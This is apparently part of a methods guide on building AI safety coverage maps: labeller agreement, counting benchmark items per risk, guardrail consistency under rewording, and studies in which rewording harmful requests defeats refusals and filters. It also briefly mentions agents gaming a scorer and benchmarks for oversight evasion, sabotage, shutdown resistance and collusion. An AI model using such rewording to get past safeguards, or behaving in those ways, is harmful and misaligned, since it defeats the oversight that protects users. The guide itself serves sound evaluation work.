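The two labellers agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 findings, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The first labeller says yes 30% of the time and the second 25%. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and both say no in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the expected agreement is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. On the usual scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement.

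Suppose that, for a rare category, each labeller says yes to 5 of the 100 findings, but only one of those is the same. They agree on 92 findings, compared with 85 in the earlier example. But chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16, which means the labellers have almost no shared idea of what the category means.

The team should therefore calculate kappa separately for each category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents, reports a fairly high kappa of 0.76 between two annotators overall, but only 0.17 for one subcategory, conflict-of-interest protections. A low kappa may only be noise in a category with very few items, so the team should report the number of items alongside it.

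Where agreement is low, the labellers should discuss the cases, rewrite the rule and label again. Agreement can remain too low even after several rounds. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two annotators match sentences from incident reports to ATT&CK techniques. They checked agreement on a sample, relabelled 981 sentences where agreement had been low, checked again and met to settle disputes. The mean kappa was 0.68, and only 65 of the 114 techniques reached the researchers' threshold of 0.7. If a category stays below the threshold after relabelling, the team would do better to merge it with its neighbour than to publish separate marks for both.

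High agreement has its own limit. It shows that people apply the rule consistently, and two people can consistently apply a bad rule.

Finally, the list of options needs an "unmapped" category because many items fit nowhere. Ryan and colleagues found that 38% of the sentences they examined described no ATT&CK technique, and Lambros and Wilson placed 2,394 of 6,639 incidents outside their 20 candidate OWASP categories. Many of those incidents were real harms, such as biased hiring tools, but not weaknesses in a language model.

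Without this option, items that fit no category end up in rows where they don't belong. The classifier behind Lambros and Wilson's incident ranking never returned "out of scope", so it assigned every incident to a risk, including the roughly 38% of human-checked incidents that belonged to none. A vague category can have the same effect. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 of the 507 most specific categories each contained ten or more distinct attack techniques, and one, for altered images, contained 126. Someone should regularly review the unmapped items and the overfull categories, because a cluster of similar items in either place may need its own category.

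### Language models as labellers

Having two people carefully label hundreds of controls or thousands of findings is expensive, so teams increasingly use a language model instead. How well this works depends on the model, the taxonomy and, most of all, the category.

Researchers often report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model found. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5, on their annotated sentences, and the best reached an F1 of 0.22. Llama 3.1 reached 0.32 when the researchers also supplied the ATT&CK definitions most relevant to each sentence.

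Vasan and colleagues gave three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, raw evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attack campaigns. The models identified ATT&CK techniques that static detection rules had missed, but they repeatedly struggled to tie the techniques they named to the evidence, so Vasan and colleagues still want an analyst to review the output.

Iyer and colleagues checked the labels a language model had assigned to 200 attacks on AI systems and found 92% of them correct. Only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabeled the same attacks, it chose the same cell of their coarser grid, which sorts attacks by target and technique, 80.5% of the time. Two human experts had agreed on the cell for 86.1% of 115 attacks.

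These averages conceal large differences between categories. When three language models voted on the OWASP category of each incident, precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (Lambros and Wilson). About seven of every eight incidents labeled as vector and embedding weaknesses belonged in another category. The models confused these weaknesses with data poisoning and general data-integrity problems. Precision was also low, at 31%, for exposure of hidden context, because attackers often extract a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so a single incident involves both. A team that used these labels to count its findings would have a fairly good row for prompt injection but a nearly meaningless one for vectors and embeddings.

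How labels are scored also matters. In one benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, the scoring program counts correct technique names anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and does not penalize wrong ones. An agent could therefore score well by naming many techniques. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) instead scores only the tags on the rule the agent submits. Anyone evaluating an automatic labeller for a coverage map should likewise score only the submitted label, since that is what goes in the cell.

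*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which labels software vulnerabilities, sets out a sensible order. The model first labels items that analysts have already labelled, and the researchers measure the agreement before it labels new ones. Each new label is stored with the model's name, a one-sentence justification and a note that a model assigned it. Readers can then tell machine labels from human ones, and a team can redo the machine labels when it changes models. One of the prompts tells the model to give a best answer for essentially every item, which is risky for a coverage map because the model should be free to answer "unmapped". A team can let the model label new items in the categories where it matched the analysts, and leave the rest to people.

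## Counting the tests behind each category

Once every test has a label, a team can count the tests that support each row of its map. This step is easy to skip because a large total looks reassuring even if some rows have no tests.

### A large total with empty rows

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into the risk categories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Following it is voluntary, but providers that do are presumed to comply with the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They must assess at least four "systemic risks": loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The code also lists more specific properties of models,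 which Prandi and colleagues organised into 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do).

The researchers chose the questions from benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents. They left out pure tests of coding and mathematics and added one newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions |
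|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied tasks that models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 790 |

A language model then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it tested, so one question could count towards several categories. The model assigned 104,640 questions to hallucination (presenting false information as fact), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. Because MMLU dominates these totals, the researchers also calculated each category's share of each benchmark and averaged the six shares. The averages were 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and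 17.2% for bias.

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research and development, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Several others had very few, with 5 questions on autonomy, 11 on self-reasoning, 15 on power-seeking, 17 on CBRN and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities.

Some rows with many questions were weaker than they looked. MMLU supplied 88,648 of the hallucination questions, but only because a wrong answer to any factual question counted as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which was built to provoke false statements, supplied 738. The ability to process images, sound and other media had 9,502 questions, 81% of all the capability labels, but most were text describing something visual. The roughly 800 questions on misalignment with human values came mostly from philosophy exams, so they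 tested knowledge of ethical theories. BBQ supplied 96.4% of the bias questions, so that row depends almost entirely on one benchmark's definition of bias.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the detailed categories under the four systemic risks, using their own judgement because the code does not link the two lists. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, against 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% is an overstatement because it consists almost entirely of hallucination and bias questions, and only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception. It also adds up category totals, so a question with two labels is counted twice. The detailed counts are much more informative than these four percentages.

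### How reliable the counts are

To check the automated labels, experts annotated 597 of the questions by hand. The researchers compared three language models against these annotations and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Agreement was good overall, but the sample is too small to test the rare categories well. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a sample of 597 will probably contain none of them, so it can't be used to estimate how many CBRN questions the model missed.

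Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even if many labels were wrong. That is plausible, because people who write exams and commonsense quizzes have little reason to test whether a model can copy itself. One of the larger counts is harder to believe. The model labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. It probably attached both labels to the same questions. Answering a hard exam question doesn't normally show whether a model is inclined to cause harm, yet the researchers treat the first count as a strength of the benchmark.

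A laboratory could also object, correctly, that public benchmarks are only part of what it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both assess biological and cyber risks, as their system cards show. Prandi and colleagues' survey lists SecureBio among the tests both companies use, but they left it out of the six benchmarks they analysed. The zeros therefore cover only those six widely reported benchmarks and can't show that laboratories leave these risks untested.

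Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but argue that tests outside the public record can't support public accountability. That is a fair point about evidence, though confidential tests can still have value. A laboratory could partly address it by publishing the number of tests in each category, with their sources and settings, while keeping the test content secret. Until it does, an outside auditor should mark the row "not disclosed" rather than "covered" or "empty".

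### What now exists for the empty categories

Public tests exist for most of the five empty categories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. All of them test agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions.

| Category with no questions in *Bench-2-CoP* | Benchmarks in the 2026 catalogue |
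|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | SHADE-Arena (covert sabotage under monitoring), AgentMisalignment (including avoidance of oversight), Shutdown Resistance |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | RepliBench (86 tasks on self-replication) |
| AI research and development | None, but the catalogue excludes tests of capability alone |
| Colluding with other AI systems | ColludeBench, Colosseum, MultiAgentFraudBench |
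| Conflict or poor coordination | No test of failures that spread from one agent to another |

RepliBench, one of these, appeared in April 2025, about four months before *Bench-2-CoP*, so part of the gap came from which benchmarks companies chose to report.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a public test set for the code's four systemic risks. It has only 1,188 items, less than 1% of the *Bench-2-CoP* total, but they come from 19 benchmarks. The researchers capped the number of items from each benchmark and removed items that were too similar. They also linked each benchmark to a specific harm, and that harm to one of the four risks, which makes the mapping easier to dispute. They concede that coverage is still uneven.

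### Several benchmarks can share the same gap

Li and colleagues sorted their 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. A benchmark counted towards a category only if testing that risk was an explicit goal, and a few counted towards two.

| Risk category | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and human control | 6 |
| Privacy and data | 6 |
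| Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse and unsafe actions | 5 |
| Direct misuse | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Effects on the environment the agent works in | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main goal. One researcher made the initial assignments, so another reader might categorize a few benchmarks differently, though probably not enough to change the general pattern.

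The best-covered rows also have gaps. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, and give the agents a restricted set of tools. The six benchmarks devoted to memory all concern deliberate attacks. None tests what happens when an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and loses a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", though this can happen without an attacker. The benchmarks on environmental effects deal almost entirely with household hazards for robots.

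Li and colleagues found that no benchmark in the catalogue systematically compared safety across languages or cultures, and that definitions of harm were overwhelmingly Western and centred on English. Only two benchmarks weighted failures by severity. In the others, an agent can lose as many points for sending an unnecessary notification as for transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

The same problems appear outside agent testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks tested single exchanges, although people often use chatbots over many turns.

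Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they test:

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Recognised risks, tested with predefined triggers | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Anticipated risks that researchers do not yet fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 |
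| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Distribution shift, where a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, is an example of an unknown known. The two benchmarks in the last row used open-ended methods, such as having language models write new tests or letting several models interact, and found behaviour that nobody had set out to test. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but 170 out of 210 is a large majority. A coverage map has the same bias because it only has rows for risks that someone has already named. A team can partly correct for this by recording how much open-ended testing it did and adding rows for what it found.

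### When two tests of one category disagree

Even a row with several benchmarks may not have a clear result. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on two benchmarks for indirect prompt injection, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The figures below are attack success rates, so higher is worse. The AgentDojo figures are averages across up to five simulated workplaces, and the InjecAgent figures are shares of 50 cases.

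| Model | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 2% |

A team that tested GPT-5.4 only with InjecAgent could mark prompt injection as covered, even though the model failed completely on AgentDojo. InjecAgent also couldn't distinguish most of the models, because 10 of the 12 scored 0%. With 50 cases, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

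The AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on them. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate by subtracting AgentDojo's security score from 1, so if they misread which direction that score runs, the best models would appear to be the worst. They argue that the vulnerability is real because the models ranked similarly in four of the five simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the score were reversed.

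Li and colleagues also compared these rankings with those from a benchmark of direct misuse and one of goal misalignment. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. This is weaker evidence of a problem, since a model could reasonably resist one risk and not another. But like Ray's results, it is a reason not to copy a mark from one row to another.

### How averages hide weak categories

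An average across rows can hide a weak category even when every row has enough tests. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 items generated from over 150 real safety policies. In the categories based on Instagram's rules, the guardrails' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

The differences within one guardrail can be even larger. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its average recall across the 12 areas in the main results was about 40%, and its recall in every area was more than ten percentage points above or below that average. Some of the low scores probably reflect rules that Meta never designed the guardrail to enforce, but a company that needs those rules enforced still has a gap.

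An average can also rise while an important category gets worse. On the Instagram items, LlamaGuard's average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. But its hate speech score fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, so a company that upgraded because of the average would have lost some protection against hate speech.

How much a weak category affects the average depends on the method of averaging. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark with 32,460 samples and 15 unsafe categories. Among the unsafe samples that belong to just one category, 2,259 concern hate speech, discrimination and harassment, but only 70 concern child abuse. If a guardrail caught 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, its recall across the pooled samples would be 88%, because nearly all of them come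 from the first group. Averaging the two categories equally would give 55%. That lower figure makes a problem easier to notice, but a guardrail that caught 55% of each category would get the same result.

Mo and colleagues report F1 scores calculated both ways, which they call micro (pooled) and macro (equal weight). Without further training, the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80.2% for deciding whether a sample was unsafe, but a micro score of 37.5% and a macro score of 26.6% for naming the right categories. A guardrail can block a harmful sample and still label it wrongly, so the low category scores don't mean that most harmful samples got through. Qwen3Guard was also trained on a different list of categories from GuardZoo's. After the researchers trained it on their own categories, its macro score rose to 70.5%.

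The more useful figure for a coverage map is the share of harmful items in each category that the guardrail flagged under any label. The team should publish that figure for every category and highlight the lowest.

### Auditing the counts

An auditor can start from the self-harm row of the invented map in the first section, where the chatbot handled 372 of 400 conversations safely, or 93%. A closer look at the 400 might find this:

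| What to count | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Distinct items | 250, after merging near-duplicates |
| Sources | Two, one of which supplied 230 of the 250 |
| Severity | 240 mild cases and 10 involving immediate danger |
| Language | All English, although a fifth of the customers write in Spanish |
| Setting | All single messages, although most real conversations are longer |

If the chatbot handled only four of the ten most serious cases safely, the overall score of 93% would barely reflect it. The team has no evidence about Spanish or longer conversations, so the mark should cover only single messages in English.

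The auditor should start from the full list of categories, so that those with no tests stay visible, and count each item once under its primary label. Near-duplicates should be merged, because even well-known sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, contain repeated items and rely on obvious trigger words. Distinct items from one source may still be very similar, which makes the effective sample size smaller than the count.

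The auditor should then read a sample of items from each row, including the fullest ones. Most of the hallucination tests in *Bench-2-CoP* were ordinary exam questions, which counting alone would not have revealed. The team should set a minimum for each row before seeing the counts, with higher minimums for the most severe harms. It can mark any row that falls short as "too few tests" to show where to write new ones.

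## Testing with reworded requests

A row of the map can have many distinct tests all worded in the same style. The invented fraud filter blocked 20 stock prompts but missed 12 of them after a colleague reworded them. A paired paraphrase test is designed to find this weakness. The tester takes requests whose correct verdict is clear, rewrites them without changing the meaning, and compares the control's verdicts on the two versions. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *CheckList* (2020) applied behavioural tests to language software in general, and *HateCheck* (2021) applied them to hate speech detectors.

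### Setting up the pairs

The original requests should be distinct, come from one category, and include some that the control misses. If a tester starts only from requests the control caught, recall can only stay the same or fall, so random variation in its verdicts will look like an effect of rewording.

The rewordings should come from more than one writer, because each writer has habits. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guardrails that judge an AI agent's next action. They rewrote 58 user instructions in six English styles: one with typing errors, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and long, one casual, and one written by a person who had not yet seen the model's attempts. Each rewrite had to keep names, dates and amounts exactly the same and could not add urgency or permission. These rules are necessary because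 a request to transfer $50 and a request to transfer "some money" may deserve different verdicts.

The tester then has to check that each rewrite kept its meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what language models choose to protect first, used a good procedure. Two AI judges from different developers compared each rewrite with the original, without seeing each other's verdicts. They checked whether the meaning was the same, the task's constraints had survived, the English was natural, and the wording had changed substantially. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge objected on any point, then read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. Testers can easily forget to require a substantial change, but a rewrite that only moves a comma is a very weak test.

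For harmful requests, the check has to cover the harm as well as the topic. One test is whether an answer to the reworded request would give the person what the original asked for. People should read at least a sample of the rewrites, and preferably all of those in the most severe categories.

The last precaution is to include a placebo, a version of each instruction with only the whitespace changed, because some models give different verdicts on the same text. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this, one guardrail, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo and 14.9% on the human paraphrases. Without the placebo, it would have looked very sensitive to wording, even though most of the changes were probably noise.

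### Comparing the verdicts

Suppose that a team tests an updated fraud filter on 100 harmful requests, each with one rewording:

| | Reworded: caught | Reworded: missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: caught | 62 | 24 | 86 |
| Original: missed | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Recall falls from 86% to 68%. McNemar's test shows whether a fall like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 70 pairs with matching verdicts and uses only the 30 where the verdict changed. If rewording made no systematic difference, about 15 verdicts would have changed in each direction. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

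(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 10.8 or more in about 0.1%, so the team can be fairly confident that rewording weakens the filter.

If fewer than about 25 verdicts change, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as for coin tosses. The original fraud filter changed its verdict on 12 of 20 prompts, always from caught to missed. The chance of 12 tosses all landing the same way is 2 in 4,096, so even that small test was strong evidence. If only five verdicts had changed, all in the same direction, the chance would have been 2 in 32, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The team should also publish both recall figures with their confidence intervals, because McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the drop.

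The label flip rate, another summary of the results, is the share of originals whose verdict changes for at least one paraphrase with the same meaning. In the table, it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. This is larger than the 18-point fall in recall because the flip rate counts changes in both directions.

Many teams will want to test several rewordings of each request. Results for rewordings of the same request tend to be similar, so ten rewordings each of 100 requests are much weaker evidence than one rewording each of 1,000 requests. The simplest solution is to choose one rewording of each request at random for McNemar's test and report the results for the others separately.

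### Harmless twins

A control that flags everything has a label flip rate of zero and perfect recall on every rewording, so the test also needs harmless twins. These are innocent requests that share the alarming words of the harmful ones. For the fraud filter, a twin might be a customer's question about how to report a stolen credit card.

XSTest is a public set of such prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) quotes one in which a pupil asks how not to "bomb the test at school". A guardrail that reacts to the word "bomb" regardless of context will block it.

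Putting the three kinds of request together helps to explain a failure:

| Harmful original | Harmful rewording | Harmless twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Allowed | The control responds to the meaning, at least for these texts |
| Flagged | Missed | Flagged | It responds to alarming words |
| Flagged | Missed | Allowed | It recognises particular texts or phrases |
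| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It flags the whole topic, or nearly everything |

One set of three can mislead, so the team should look for the most common pattern across the category. Testing ordinary harmless requests helps the team interpret the last pattern. If the control allows those requests but flags the twins, it is probably blocking the topic.

### Label flips in six guardrails

*Guarding the Meaning*, a 2025 paper by Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm, measured how often six open guardrails changed their labels when a chatbot's response was reworded. It tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Because the paper reworded responses rather than users' requests, its results apply most directly to output filters.

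The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses and paraphrased them, then judged which paraphrases had kept the original meaning. Each guardrail scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cutoff of 0.5. In one example, a guardrail gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

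Pinneri and Louizos sorted the originals into three bands according to the guardrail's own score. The figures are label flip rates:

| Guardrail | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
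| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising because a small change in score can move a response across the threshold between safe and unsafe. Flips in the unsafe band are more worrying. Four of the six guardrails called at least one paraphrase safe for at least half of the responses they had confidently called unsafe. Safe verdicts almost never changed. An output filter with this pattern would seldom annoy users but could easily let a reworded harmful response through.

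These rates measure consistency, not accuracy. The bands depend on how the guardrail rated the original, so a flip from unsafe to safe sometimes corrects a mistake. This matters particularly for ShieldGemma, which correctly classified only 48% of the responses in BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. The unsafe band may also contain few responses. For instance, 5 flips out of 14 would give Granite Guardian 2B's rate of 35.71%.

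A larger problem is that the same small model wrote and checked the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. They counted pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 as equivalent, and only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted met that standard. A confidence cut-off of 0.95 raised this to 83%, but the judge then accepted only 14.5% of the equivalent pairs. Its error rate on the actual paraphrases may have been lower, since the model had written those to keep the same meaning.

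Some rewordings that changed the meaning still ended up in the test. One guardrail scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", at 0.90. The new version allows authorised people in, so a different score was reasonable, but the test counts it as a flip.

The researchers also wrote and checked two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. Llama Guard 8B's average score for each refusal was above 0.95, but in some conversations a reworded refusal scored more than 0.9 below the original. These sets don't depend on the small model's judgement. They suggest that large swings happen but are not typical.

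If a flip rate counts every text for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, it also grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of ten will change it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three paraphrases it is 14%, and with twenty it is 64%. Real paraphrases of one text are not independent, so the rate usually rises more slowly. Even so, two flip rates are comparable only if the testers tried the same number of paraphrases. A team should publish that number and the share of individual paraphrases that changed the verdict.

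### Training guardrails to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guardrails to be more consistent. For each set of paraphrases, they calculated a target score and adjusted the guardrail to bring its scores closer to that target. The method needs no human labels, but its results depend on the target. When they used the average score, the guardrails became more consistent partly by classifying more text as safe, and their accuracy fell.

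They therefore based the target on how the scores were spread. If most scores were low and a few were much higher, they used the 25th percentile, so that the few high scores could not raise the target. If a few were much lower than the rest, they used the 75th percentile. If the scores were evenly spread, they used the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

The flip rate, averaged over the three bands and six guardrails, fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five guardrails and was almost unchanged for the sixth. But the banded rates make the improvement look larger than it is, because training also moves responses from one band to another. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores more or less extreme without moving any across the 0.5 line, so every verdict stays the same. It still cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous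 band from 50% to 3%.

The researchers also report flip rates using a single cutoff of 0.5, which are more relevant to a filter that either blocks a response or lets it through. After training, the average flip rate for responses the guardrails originally labeled unsafe fell from 68% to 45%. For responses originally labeled safe, the rate rose in five of the six guardrails but was still below 4% in all six.

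The final test used four styles that were absent from the training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guardrail | Unsafe band, before → after | Safe band, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
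| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Flips in the unsafe band fell for all six guardrails, so the benefit of the training extended beyond the paraphrases used in it. But flips in the safe band rose for three of them. A company that retrained Granite Guardian 8B this way could get more false alarms on unusual writing and only a small improvement in the unsafe band. The test used familiar content in new styles, so it provides little evidence about kinds of attack that are absent from the guardrails' training data.

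### Test sets full of alarming words

Many published safety scores come from two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that these sets make models look safer than they are because the harmful intent in the requests is so obvious. One of the most frequent phrases is "without getting caught", which someone with a real criminal plan has good reason to leave out.

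The requests are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the requests in each set were to one another, and did the same for samples of equal size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests still had a near-duplicate. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its mathematics sample. Merging duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 left 207 requests from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench.

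They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, remove the alarming words while keeping the purpose, and gave both versions to ten models. This was a test of the models' trained refusals, without separate guardrails. The figures are mean attack success rates, counted as the share of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Test set | Original requests | After removing alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
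| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter designed the method on AdvBench and HarmBench, so the similar result on StrongREJECT shows that the method wasn't tailored to those two sets. If the rewritten requests ask for the same thing as the originals, most of the refusals on these test sets depended on wording.

It is harder to establish whether the rewrites ask for the same thing as the originals. Besides changing the wording, the procedure also moved requests from real-world settings to invented ones, such as games. A model may have refused an original because of its vocabulary, or answered the new version because it looked like fiction. Golchin and Wetter could have separated these effects by testing one set of rewrites with neutral words and no fiction, and another with fiction and the original words.

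GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers. It had to compare each answer with the original harmful purpose, and an answer to a rewritten request counted only if it was both unsafe and practical in the real world. This should have excluded many rewrites that had drifted into harmless fiction. Three human experts checked 100 of the answers, and the model agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. However, having people compare the original and rewritten requests directly would be better evidence that the harm stayed the same.

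Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that free test sets are inadequate. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so 87.54% isn't an estimate for current models. The results are more useful as a warning about the test sets, because a mark on a coverage map may still be based on an old AdvBench score.

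### Keeping the harm fixed

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a similar idea with a better check on meaning. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public sets and prepared each at three levels of explicitness: indirect, direct and blunt. Two AI judges had to confirm that the purpose stayed the same. Two people then checked a sample and agreed, although they had some trouble telling direct versions from blunt ones.

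Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts, which raises all three figures but keeps the comparison fair. To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, and in 297 of these cases (86%) both graders found at least one answer harmful.

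Karne also gave the requests to four guardrails, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests they flagged was:

| Guardrail | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

A team that tested Llama Guard 3 only with blunt requests would report a recall of 94%, even though it catches about one in seven of the indirect ones. This strongly supports Golchin and Wetter's general claim, though the effect on refusals was smaller. Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests, compared with averages of 79% to 88% in their study. The studies used different models and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't show how much the fictional settings contributed. Karne's results also leave out the most sensitive categories, because the model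 used to reword the requests refused to reword those.

The model and the guardrails tended to fail on the same requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softer, the best guardrail missed 153 and the worst missed 321. A map that lists trained refusals and an input filter in the same row can therefore make them falsely appear to be independent layers. Testers can check for overlapping failures by calculating the filter's recall on only the requests that the model answers.

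Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard with different mixtures of examples, adjusting it each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The results show why harmless twins belong in the test:

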